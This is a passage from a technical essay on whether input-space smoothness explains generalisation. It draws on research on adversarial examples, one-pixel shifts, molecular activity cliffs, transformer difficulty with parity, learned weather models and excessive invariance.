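Trained image classifiers resemble a rule that jumps in thousands of places and is still 95% accurate. They label new photographs well, yet a change too small for a person to see can make them mislabel almost any of those photographs. Anyone who holds that smoothness makes generalisation possible has to explain how networks this sensitive to small changes still generalise.

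### The discovery of adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) write in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that researchers had until then taken a deep network's success very close to a training example for granted. Researchers thought the impressive thing was its success far from any training example, for instance on a familiar object seen from a new angle.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether small changes to a photograph could change the label a network gives it. Given a photograph x and a wrong label, they looked for the smallest change r that makes the network give that label to x + r. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they used an optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss on the wrong label. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They got AlexNet to label a varied set of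 photographs "ostrich" with changes that averaged about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 256 grey levels.

Random changes cause far fewer errors than tailored ones. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network had a test error of 1.64%. Tailored changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel made it mislabel every training image. Gaussian noise, which adds to each pixel an amount drawn independently from a bell curve, caused no errors at a size of 0.1 and an error rate of only 5% at a size of 0.3.

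Adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial examples made for the first network fooled the second 5.9% of the time, and 43% of the time when the changes were enlarged to a size of 0.1. Random noise of that size fooled it 2.7% of the time. The two networks had no training images in common, so accidents of training can't easily explain why many of the same changes fooled both.

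Szegedy and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet. These bounds multiply to about 790,000, but the whole network's true constant may be far lower.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" tentatively suggests that errors occupy "pockets" of extremely low probability that are found near almost every input, much as there are rational numbers near every real number. This can't be literally correct for a network with a finite Lipschitz constant, because every input that it labels correctly with a positive score margin is surrounded by a region of some positive radius that contains no errors. The errors can at most be close to these inputs, not arbitrarily close, and why they are so close still needs explaining.

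More than a decade later, Luo and colleagues still count adversarial vulnerability among the major concerns in building reliable networks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that the problem affects most networks of a standard design for images.

### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a linear score is vulnerable. Such a score, w · x, multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, so changing the input by η changes the score by w · η. If no value may change by more than ε, the most damaging choice is to change every value by exactly ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. All the terms then push the same way, and the score moves by

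ε · m · n,

where n is the number of input values and m is the average size of a weight.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. With weights of size 0.01, changing each value by 8/255 (eight grey levels) in the direction that lowers the score reduces it by about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the terms cancel and the score typically moves by ε · m · √n, or about 0.017. For an image with a score of 0.5, the tailored change lowers the score to about −0.46, while a random change of the same size per value will almost never bring it below zero.

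This score is smooth by one common measure of distance and steep by another. If we measure an input change by its straight-line length, the score's Lipschitz constant is the length of the vector w, which is about 0.55. If we measure the change by its largest single entry, the constant is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, or 30.7. The tailored change moves the score so far because its straight-line length is 1.74, although no single value changes by more than 0.031.

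Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers build neural networks from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. Their attack, the fast gradient sign method, treats the network as if it were linear near the input. It uses one gradient calculation, rather than a long search, to find how the loss changes with each input value, then moves every value by ε in the direction that raises the loss.

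They tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits easy to read. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error got 99% of the altered digits wrong. A neural network trained on all ten digits got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Training the network on digits with random changes of ±0.25 to each pixel reduced this error only to 86.2%, as expected from the arithmetic, because random changes mostly cancel and so rarely produce difficult examples.

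However, having many inputs is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. If we split every pixel into four identical ones and divide its weight by four, n quadruples, m falls to a quarter and their product stays the same. The weights also have to be large compared with the score. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), a textbook, gives the condition that |w · x| is much smaller than the length of w. It also shows that, when the correct rule is linear too, adversarial examples exist if the input has a larger margin under the correct rule than under the classifier. Otherwise, a change that flips the classifier's label might also flip the right answer.

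A direct test counts against the linear explanation, at least in its strict form. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced the regions along a straight line from an image to its fast-gradient adversarial example. The image and the adversarial example lay in different regions, and the line crossed more regions than lines in random directions did. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. The result does rule out exact linearity between an image and its adversarial example. But the explanation's arithmetic could hold approximately if the slopes in successive regions are similar, because the small contributions would still add up.

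### From rare errors in noise to close errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an argument that doesn't depend on how the classifier works. Suppose we make many copies of a photograph that the classifier labels correctly, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Suppose also that the noise never changes the right label, and that the classifier gets 1% of the copies wrong.

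If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it affects whether a noisy copy crosses it. This part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many input values there are. It exceeds 2.33σ in the direction of the boundary with a probability of 1%, so if the model misclassifies 1% of noisy copies, the boundary must be 2.33σ from the original photograph. A typical noisy copy is also about 2.33σ from the boundary, since noise is as likely to move the photograph away from it as towards it.

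The whole noise vector is much longer, with a length close to σ · √n, because it has a component in every direction. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet classifiers, has 150,528 values, so the noise has a length of about 388σ. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer to the original image than the noisy copies are, even though 99% of those copies get the right label.

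A curved boundary can't improve matters for the noisy copies. By a classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, at least half of them lie within a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error, where μ is the error rate on the copies (below one half) and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below t. For μ = 0.01 this is 2.33σ. The bound is exact for a flat boundary, and every other shape with the same error rate leaves the typical copy at least as close to an error.

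This distance grows very slowly as accuracy improves. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles it, to 4.75σ. For the typical copy to be 10σ away from any error, the error rate would have to be below 10^−23, which is too low for any test to confirm. So a classifier can be almost perfect on average and still have errors very close to most of its test inputs.

The theorem limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error, but not how far the original photograph can be. A classifier could fail only on the 1% of copies with the longest noise, which are those with noise longer than about 390σ. Because the length of the noise varies so little in 150,528 dimensions, a typical copy would be within 1.7σ of an error, as the theorem requires, but the original would be about 390σ from one.

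Ford and colleagues tested whether real classifiers are like this, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time, then ran an attack to find the error nearest to the original image. Most of the distances to these errors were close to what a flat boundary would give. In two-dimensional slices through the input space, errors found with random noise and errors found by the attack belonged to the same connected region, which is evidence against isolated pockets of error.

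The estimate can still be far off for a single image. An ImageNet network labelled a picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time when noise with a length of about 31 was added. If the boundary were flat, the nearest "poodle" would be at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label, the attack found an "indri" (a kind of lemur) at 0.024.

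This argument removes much of the paradox without refuting the weaker version of the smoothness view. If 99% of the noisy copies keep the right label, the classifier's error changes little on average, and the bounds based on average steepness require only that. The argument does refute the idea that a network needs a wide margin around each input to be accurate on new inputs.

### Predictive but fragile features

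Ford and colleagues' geometry describes where the errors are, but not what the network responds to when it makes them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial directions carry real evidence about the label, rather than simply being flaws that a better network would lack.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average, which means the feature is correlated with the label. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive even when someone makes the worst permitted change to each input. A feature that is useful but not robustly useful helps predict the label on unaltered inputs, but permitted changes can remove or reverse the correlation.

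Suppose, for example, that each of 3,072 input values is 0.02 for a cat and −0.02 for a dog, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The sign of any one value gives the right label only 52% of the time. Averaging all the values reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.009, so the sign of the average is right 98.7% of the time. If we then shift every value by 8/255 towards the other class, the sign of the average is right only 10% of the time. Training that rewards accuracy alone will still favour using the average.

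Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain such features. They chose a target class for each training image, altered the image very slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The results look to a person like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled images and tested it on unaltered photographs with the right labels.

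In one version, they picked the target classes at random. In the other, each class had a fixed target, so every cat image might have the label "bird", for example. The table shows the share of ordinary test images that the new network labelled correctly.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images with right labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
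| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. With fixed targets, a network that learned from the visible content would do worse, because it would label every cat as a bird. The new network could only have got 43.7% right by learning something from the alterations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues took a network trained to resist adversarial examples and built a new training set that kept mainly the features it used. For each original image, they adjusted an unrelated image until the network's internal response to it matched its response to the original. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the set with an ordinary network instead, the same training produced good accuracy but almost no robustness. Since the training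 method was the same in both cases, the difference in robustness must come from the data.

This may also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another. Two networks trained on different photographs of the same kinds of things tend to learn the same fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues compared five network designs and found that those that learned most from the fixed-target images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original network.

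If they are right, part of a network's accuracy on new photographs comes from the very directions in which it is steep. That is a stronger claim than saying that accuracy and jumps can coexist. (Whether robustness must therefore cost accuracy is a separate dispute, which a later section covers.)

#### The replies

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) objected to the random-target experiment. When the labels are random, the visible features are initially uncorrelated with them, so even a slight shift of those features towards the target class gives a new network something to learn. Goh took ten features that were provably robust to small changes and trained a linear classifier on them alone. With the random-target images it reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so robust features can account for much of the 63.3%. (Goh compares the 23.5% with 88%, the figure for the ImageNet subset.)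 With the fixed-target images it reached only 6.8%, less than guessing, which makes the fixed-target result the better evidence.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network might merely be copying the old one, since the old network determined how each image was altered. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that the effect appears across different network designs, so the new network can't be copying weights. They add that if it copies the features the old network used, this supports their view, because copying useless features would not make it accurate on ordinary photographs.

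Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that another kind of adversarial example exists. He searched for changes that fool one network while ten others, trained on the same data, still give the right answer. These changes fooled the target network 99.3% of the time but fooled a freshly trained network only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a standard attack. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, the new network got 2.8% of ordinary test images right, compared with 33.2% for the standard attack, so the changes contained nothing useful for classifying ordinary images.

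Nakkiran also built a task that has no fragile features. The images are all black or all white with a little noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can solve it perfectly, even if someone changes every pixel by up to 0.9 on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after a single pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Nakkiran attributes the fragility to fitting noisy labels, because any model that fits different labels on nearby training points must have a high Lipschitz constant.

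Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do for the problem to remain after the flaws are removed. They also note that the examples that do not transfer to other models are the same ones from which models learn nothing useful in training, which fits their account of transfer.

It is less clear whether these features are real aspects of the world or artefacts. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical essay, raises this question and recounts experiments in which people agreed well above chance with the labels that networks gave to some kinds of adversarial image, so people may be able to perceive some of the features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compares how useful the features are across different ways of training a network,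 and disputes that they are real. The case against smoothness does not depend on whether they are real, because they helped the networks to label photographs from the same source correctly either way.

### Changes that nobody chose

Networks also fail under small changes that nobody tailored to them, which matters if adversarial examples rarely occur unless someone looks for them. Ford and colleagues found one such failure by accident while using Hendrycks and Dietterich's collection of damaged photographs. A network trained on noisy images was 57% accurate on the most severe Gaussian noise when they added the noise themselves, but only 10% accurate on the published copies, which differ only in having been saved as compressed files. People find it hard to tell the two versions apart.

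Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often moving a picture by one pixel changed a network's top answer, without searching for a damaging shift. They tested several convolutional networks, then the standard design for images, on 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. When they cut a square out of each photograph, as developers do in training, and moved the square by one pixel, the top answer changed for about 5% to 14% of the images. When they shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the answer changed for 11% to 29%.

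The higher figures combine a small change with a distribution shift, because the networks had not been trained on shrunken pictures in black frames. The range of 5% to 14% is the relevant one for accuracy on new inputs from the same source. Accuracy also limits how often a classifier's answer can change under a random shift. If the classifier is wrong on a share e of the original images and on the same share of the shifted ones, it must be right on both versions of at least 1 − 2e of them, so its answer can change on at most 2e. For a classifier with 5% error, that is at most 10% of the images. Accuracy puts no such limit on how often the worst shift changes the answer.

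#### Why one pixel matters

The result surprised people because convolutional networks seem designed to be unaffected by shifts. Each layer slides small filters across the picture, so moving the picture by one pixel should move the filters' responses by one pixel. If the network adds up the responses over all positions, the total should not change.

The trouble comes from subsampling, which keeps only every second (or third, or fourth) response to save computation. Suppose a filter outputs 1 when a dog's eye is exactly at its centre and 0 otherwise. If the network keeps only the even-numbered positions, an eye at position 4 gives a total of 1, but an eye at position 5 gives 0. In one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, subsampling in successive layers kept only every 60th position in each direction. The total is then guaranteed to stay exactly the same only for shifts by multiples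 of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600.

Signal engineers call this aliasing. By the sampling theorem, samples preserve a signal only if there are at least two per cycle of its fastest variation. The standard precaution is to blur the signal first, which removes the fast variation. Azulay and Weiss use a short example to show why this only partly works in a neural network. They blur a single 1 in a row of zeros with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Keeping every second value then gives either (0, 4, 4, 0) or (1, 6, 1, 0), depending on where the 1 was. Both add up to 8, so the total doesn't depend on position. But networks also contain non-linear steps, such as one that sets every value up to 5 to zero. After that step the totals are 0 and 6, so they depend on position again.

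The predictions of networks retrained with such blurring still changed about 15% of the time when the picture was small and on a black background. Removing subsampling altogether eliminated such changes on CIFAR-10 with similar accuracy, but it requires too much computation to be practical for large images.

Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, propose building filters from smooth curves. They prove that, with these filters, moving the picture by s pixels changes the output by at most C · |s|, even with subsampling. This is a Lipschitz bound in the size of the shift. For a single layer, though, their C grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so the guarantee may be very weak for a large image.

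Developers also train networks on randomly shifted copies of each photograph, which should teach them to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss found that networks do learn this, but that it generalises mainly to pictures that resemble the training data. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and nearly all the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet are close-ups of a face in the middle of the frame. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the networks' answers for test images that closely resembled training images, but it changed them nearly 30% of the time for the least typical images.

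#### Larger models and a remedy

Shifman and Weiss (*Lost in Translation*, 2024) asked whether training on far more data had solved the problem. They tested OpenCLIP, trained on two billion captioned images, and DINOv2, both among the best openly available models at the time. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and shifted each one to imitate a slight turn of the camera, so that one column of pixels left the frame on one side and a new one entered on the other. The main object stayed fully in view.

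Their main result is that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the model's internal representation for about 40% of images. The test is strict. For each photograph, it finds which of 1,300 other pictures of the same class has the most similar representation in the model, and it counts a failure if any one-pixel shift changes that match. The model's label changes much less often, as the table shows.

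| Model | Accuracy | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Closest match changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| DINOv2 with crop selection | 82.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 4.9% |

Shifman and Weiss measured OpenCLIP's accuracy by a different method, so it is not directly comparable with the others. The closest match can change because two pictures of the same kind of dog were nearly tied, which would not matter for most uses. The label changes are harder to dismiss, because a model that was right 84% of the time still gave one photograph in fifteen a different label when the photograph moved by a single pixel in the worst direction.

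The last row shows their remedy, which leaves the network unchanged. A fixed formula, which doesn't need to recognise anything, scores every 140-by-140 square within the 224-by-224 image, and the network receives only the square with the highest score. Moving the image by one pixel leaves nearly all of these squares available, so the same one usually scores highest and the network receives exactly the same input. Shifman and Weiss prove that if the highest score is equally likely to fall on any square, the worst one-pixel shift can change which square is chosen for at most 9% of images.

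With this remedy, the worst shift changed DINOv2's closest match for under 5% of images, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The network is no smoother than before, and its output can still jump whenever a shift changes which square scores highest.

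## The case that raw input distance is the wrong measure of closeness

Changing one letter turns "The bridge is now safe to cross" into "The bridge is not safe to cross", which means the opposite. "People can walk over the bridge again without danger" means much the same as the first sentence, yet turning one into the other takes more than 20 single-character edits. A model that uses such notices to advise walkers should give the same advice for the first sentence and its paraphrase, and the opposite advice when "now" becomes "not".

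Those who think raw distance is the wrong measure want a model to keep its answer under changes that don't matter and to change it abruptly where the right answer does. Shifman and Weiss's crop selection keeps a model's answer the same when a picture shifts slightly.

Continuity in characters is not necessary for accuracy, because a perfect reader of bridge notices jumps between "now" and "not". It is not sufficient either. Suppose the right answers at two inputs x and y differ by Δ, and the inputs are a distance r apart. The model's outputs at x and y differ by at most L_f · r, so its errors have to make up the rest of the difference:

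error at x + error at y ≥ Δ − L_f · r.

Two notices can differ by a single edit even though the correct output is 1 ("safe") for one and 0 ("unsafe") for the other. If the model's output changes by at most 0.1 per edit, its errors on the two notices add up to at least 0.9. A small L_f, the limit on how much the output can change per edit, helps when the target is smooth but forces errors where the target jumps.

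### Targets that jump

Drug chemists call two molecules an activity cliff if their structures are very similar but one is far more potent against the same protein. Van Tilborg, Alenicheva and Grisoni (2022), in *Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs*, tested 24 learning methods on potency data for 30 proteins. They counted two molecules as similar if their fragments, their cores, or the text strings that encode their structures matched by more than 90%. A similar pair was a cliff if the potencies differed at least tenfold, which is 1 unit on chemists' logarithmic scale. By the inequality above, a model that predicts the same potency for both molecules in a cliff is wrong by at least 0.5 units on one of them.

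A software bug affected the original figures, so these come from *Correction to "Exposing the Limitations of Molecular Machine Learning with Activity Cliffs"* (2023). Between 9% and 54% of the molecules in each data set belonged to at least one cliff. The method that did best on cliffs on average had a typical error 0.080 units higher on cliff molecules than on all test molecules, a factor of 1.2 in potency. The largest gap for any method on any protein was 0.52 units, a factor of 3.3. These gaps somewhat understate the effect because "all test molecules" includes the cliff molecules. Methods that used chemist-designed features did better than deep networks that learned from the raw structures.

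Newer models still have this weakness. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Molecular Similarity Works*, split their data so that one molecule in a cliff tended to be in the training set and the other in the test set. On three quantum-chemical properties, errors were at least 15% higher in regions with many cliffs. *Tabular foundation models for in-context prediction of molecular properties* (2026) also reports higher errors on cliff molecules in most cases. But most of these increases are modest, which fits the average-case version of the smoothness view, where some steep places are allowed as long as the loss usually changes little between neighbours.

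Contact between rigid bodies also produces jumps. Suppose we drop a ball and want to predict its velocity 0.45 seconds later. If we drop it from 1 metre, it is still just above the floor and falling at 4.4 metres per second. If we drop it from 99 centimetres, it has just bounced and, if it lost no speed, is rising at 4.4 metres per second. A real ball takes a moment to deform and spring back, so its velocity changes very steeply rather than instantly. The ball's height does not jump, because it is less than a centimetre above the floor in both cases.

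### Parity and Boolean sensitivity

Parity is the extreme case of a target that changes abruptly between nearby inputs. The input is a string of n bits, and the answer is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so each string's closest neighbours all have the opposite answer. A nearest-neighbour rule that had seen every string except one would get that one wrong.

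The Lipschitz constant is no help in describing such functions. If we measure distance by the number of differing bits and write the two answers as 0 and 1, every function that isn't constant has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, because its answer has to change across some single flip. What varies is how many flips change it. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, write the two answers as −1 and 1 and define the sensitivity of f at x as

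s(x, f) = ¼ · Σ |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|²,

where the sum runs over all n bits. Each flip that changes the answer adds 1 to the sensitivity and every other flip adds 0. The average sensitivity is the mean of s over all strings of length n. For strings of 101 bits it is 101 for parity, about 8 for majority (whether ones outnumber zeros) and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

Transformers learn the first-bit and majority functions well but have great difficulty with parity, and those that learn it on short strings usually fail on longer ones. Older recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, learn parity easily. Researchers have constructed transformers by hand that compute parity, so a lack of expressive power can't explain the difficulty.

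Hahn and Rofin trace the difficulty to the way a transformer combines information. Self-attention takes a weighted average over positions, so one bit among n typically contributes about 1/n of the result. For parity, that tiny contribution has to flip the output. Layer normalisation can magnify it, since it divides a layer's values by their standard deviation, which may be very small. If B is the total magnification and C is a quantity that grows with the size of the weights, they prove that

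C · (average of B²) ≥ (average sensitivity) / √(n log n) − H/n,

where H is the number of attention heads in each layer. For parity, the right-hand side grows about sevenfold between 100 bits and 10,000 bits, so the weights or the magnification must grow with the length of the string. For majority and the first-bit function it doesn't grow.

Strong magnification also makes the network fragile to changes in its own weights. Hahn and Rofin prove that if a sufficiently wide transformer computes parity, a tiny random change to its weights alters its output on long strings by a mean square of about 1, the same error as always outputting 0, halfway between the two answers. Weight settings that compute parity are therefore isolated among settings that don't. This suggests that training, which adjusts weights in small steps, is unlikely to find them, but the theorem doesn't prove this because it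 describes how the loss depends on the weights, not the path that training takes. The theorem also covers only very long inputs and transformers in which every position can use information from every other, whereas most language models let each token use only earlier ones.

The experiments agree with the theory at short lengths. On strings of 4 to 30 bits, networks trained on parity became steadily more sensitive to weight changes as length increased, while those trained on the other functions were orders of magnitude less sensitive. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, showing them 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 strings. With the remaining strings filled in by the network, the learned function was less sensitive on average to single-bit flips than the true one. Transformers therefore tend to learn functions that are smooth in the input bits, even when the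 target function is not.

Parity becomes easy if the network writes down intermediate results. It outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. The final answer still changes whenever any single input bit flips, but each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. The sensitivity of each step therefore stays constant however long the string is, and the trained networks remained insensitive to weight changes even at lengths of around 300.

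### Models that are smoother than the world

Weather is a natural system that reacts strongly to small changes. Tiny differences in the starting conditions grow very fast in storm clouds, spread outwards, and change the weather across the globe after about two weeks. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect.

Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, tested whether Pangu-Weather, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather, reproduces the butterfly effect. They ran five forecasts whose starting conditions differed by only a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty, and used the variance of the wind between the forecasts to measure how far they drifted apart. In a physics-based model, the variance grew explosively within hours. In Pangu-Weather, it grew only 3.1-fold in three days and was then about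 100,000 times too small. Yet Pangu-Weather's three-day wind forecasts were slightly more accurate than the physics-based model's. When the starting conditions differed by the full uncertainty, its forecasts also drifted apart at a mostly realistic rate.

In a follow-up, Selz and Craig (2026) tested six learned weather models, and none reproduced the effect in a physically consistent way. Some showed fast early growth, but it was spread evenly across the map instead of following rain and storms. In two models, this growth disappeared on a different kind of processor, so it was numerical noise.

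Models built to produce a range of forecasts don't clearly do better. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four of them. At scales of about 400 kilometres, three started with differences between forecasts that were already as large as they could realistically get, so there was no early growth to observe. The fourth, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with differences more than ten times too small, and they didn't grow as they should have.

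Making a model less smooth can make its forecasts worse. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the four published versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours ahead at each step. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. In the 1-hour version, small errors grew rapidly, much as in a physics-based model, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. The 1-hour version has to run 24 times as often, so accumulated error may account for part of this loss.

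Hassanzadeh and colleagues found cleaner evidence in a simplified system of 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced the rapid error growth, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow variables at longer intervals. The networks trained on only the slow variables had learned the average effect of the fast variables without the errors that the fast variables amplify.

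A model's output should not necessarily jump wherever the true outcome does, because the best prediction depends on the information the model has. Future weather can change sharply with a tiny change in the exact state of the clouds, but instruments record only part of that state. The best single forecast from those records is roughly an average over all the cloud patterns that fit them, and that average changes much more gradually. This smoothness becomes a fault when someone uses the model to judge how far ahead weather is predictable, or how much better measurements would help.

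Smoothness is harder to justify in models that predict how a protein and a small molecule, called a ligand, fit together. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered the 11 amino acids that line the site where the enzyme CDK2 binds the ligand ATP. In one version they replaced all 11 with glycine, which removes the side chains that hold ATP in place. In another they used phenylalanine, whose bulky rings should fill the pocket and push ATP out.

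When Masters and colleagues replaced the residues in the binding site with glycine, all four models they tested, including AlphaFold 3, kept ATP in much the same position. With phenylalanine instead, some of the models moved ATP a little, but two left it entirely within the site, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 protein-ligand pairs. Whichever way they disrupted the site, the model kept the ligand in the same place for more than half of the pairs it had originally predicted correctly.

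The glycine result is open to some doubt, because nobody measured where the ligands go in these altered proteins and the models have to place a ligand somewhere even if it wouldn't bind. The overlapping atoms in the phenylalanine test are clearer errors, because two atoms cannot occupy the same space. The models did respond to some changes. When the researchers added methyl groups to a sugar ligand one at a time, one model moved the ligand out of the pocket at the first addition and two others moved it out gradually.

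### Excessive invariance

Image classifiers can also ignore changes that matter. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that they could take almost any image in MNIST or ImageNet and change the content that determines its class without changing the network's internal activations. They call this excessive invariance. Robot policies that ignore their instructions, which a later section covers, have a similar fault.

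"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" attributes networks' insensitivity to some meaningful changes in an image partly to cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. Cross-entropy rewards a network for giving the right label a high probability. Once part of the evidence in an image is enough for that, the network gains very little by using the rest. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can do well by recognising grass, and its answer may not change when someone replaces the cow with a horse.

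Training for robustness can make excessive invariance worse. In a 28 by 28 image of a handwritten 1, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changing eight pixels from 0 to 1 can add the bar that turns it into a 7. The straight-line length of this change is √8, or about 2.83. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 has almost the same length, 2.80, but leaves the digit easy to read. A classifier that keeps its label under every change of length up to 2.83 correctly ignores the fainter change, but it also ignores the bar, so if it labels the 1 correctly, it will mislabel the 7.

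Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested leading robust classifiers, including some whose robustness to small changes had been mathematically proved. They altered images by amounts small enough for the proof to cover, and human labellers judged that the images now belonged to a different class. The classifiers still gave the images their original labels, as the proof guaranteed. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, report that robust classifiers were more vulnerable to such changes than ordinary ones.

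A classifier can have this fault and still score well on ordinary test data, because standard data sets contain what Tramèr and colleagues call overly robust features, which predict the label in the data set but stay the same under changes large enough to alter the true label. Suppose every 7 in a data set was written on dark paper. A classifier that relies on the paper's darkness would be accurate on test images from the same source and very robust to small changes, without using the 7's bar at all. Making it more robust in straight-line distance would not reveal the problem.

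The result doesn't count against robustness to changes too small to alter any label, since a classifier can in principle resist all of these without ignoring anything that matters. But the same radius has to apply in every direction, and changing eight meaningful pixels can move an image as far in straight-line distance as adding faint noise to all of it.

### Choosing the distance before seeing the answers

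If raw distance is wrong, we need to specify another distance, and it is easy to choose one that explains nothing. For any target t, we can define the distance between inputs x and y as |t(x) − t(y)|. Every non-constant target, including parity, then has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Anyone who chooses the distance after seeing the results can therefore attribute every success to smoothness and every failure to a poor choice of distance. This distance is also useless for prediction, because measuring how far a new input is from a training example would require knowing the new input's target value.

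The view has content only if the distance comes from somewhere other than the answers it is meant to explain. There are several candidates.

#### Known symmetries

Sometimes we know in advance that certain changes to an input can't affect the answer. The parity of a bit string doesn't depend on the order of its bits, so we can treat all strings with the same number of ones as identical. For 20 bits, this reduces 1,048,576 strings to 21 cases, and one example of each is enough to learn the whole function. But the function is no smoother, because adding a one still changes the parity, so neighbouring cases have opposite answers.

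An assumed symmetry can also be wrong. Turning a picture of a cat upside down leaves it a picture of a cat, but doing the same to a 6 produces a 9. Stereoisomers, molecules with the same atoms and bonds in a different three-dimensional arrangement, are a less obvious example from chemistry. Many standard measures of molecular similarity ignore this arrangement. *The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues, 2026) points out that these measures can put two stereoisomers at a distance of zero even if their potencies differ. A model that receives only a description without the arrangement cannot predict both potencies correctly.

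#### Human judgement

For handwritten digits, people's judgement nearly defines the right answer, which is why Tramèr and colleagues could use human labellers to establish that a label had changed. Human judgement works less well where the answer doesn't depend on people. A protein may respond differently to two molecules that a chemist would call nearly identical. Even in photographs, Ilyas and colleagues found patterns that people don't notice but that help to predict the label, so a distance based on what people notice would discard useful evidence. People can also compare only a small number of pairs, and extending their judgements to all other inputs requires another learned model, whose output may also jump between similar inputs.

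#### Physical parameters

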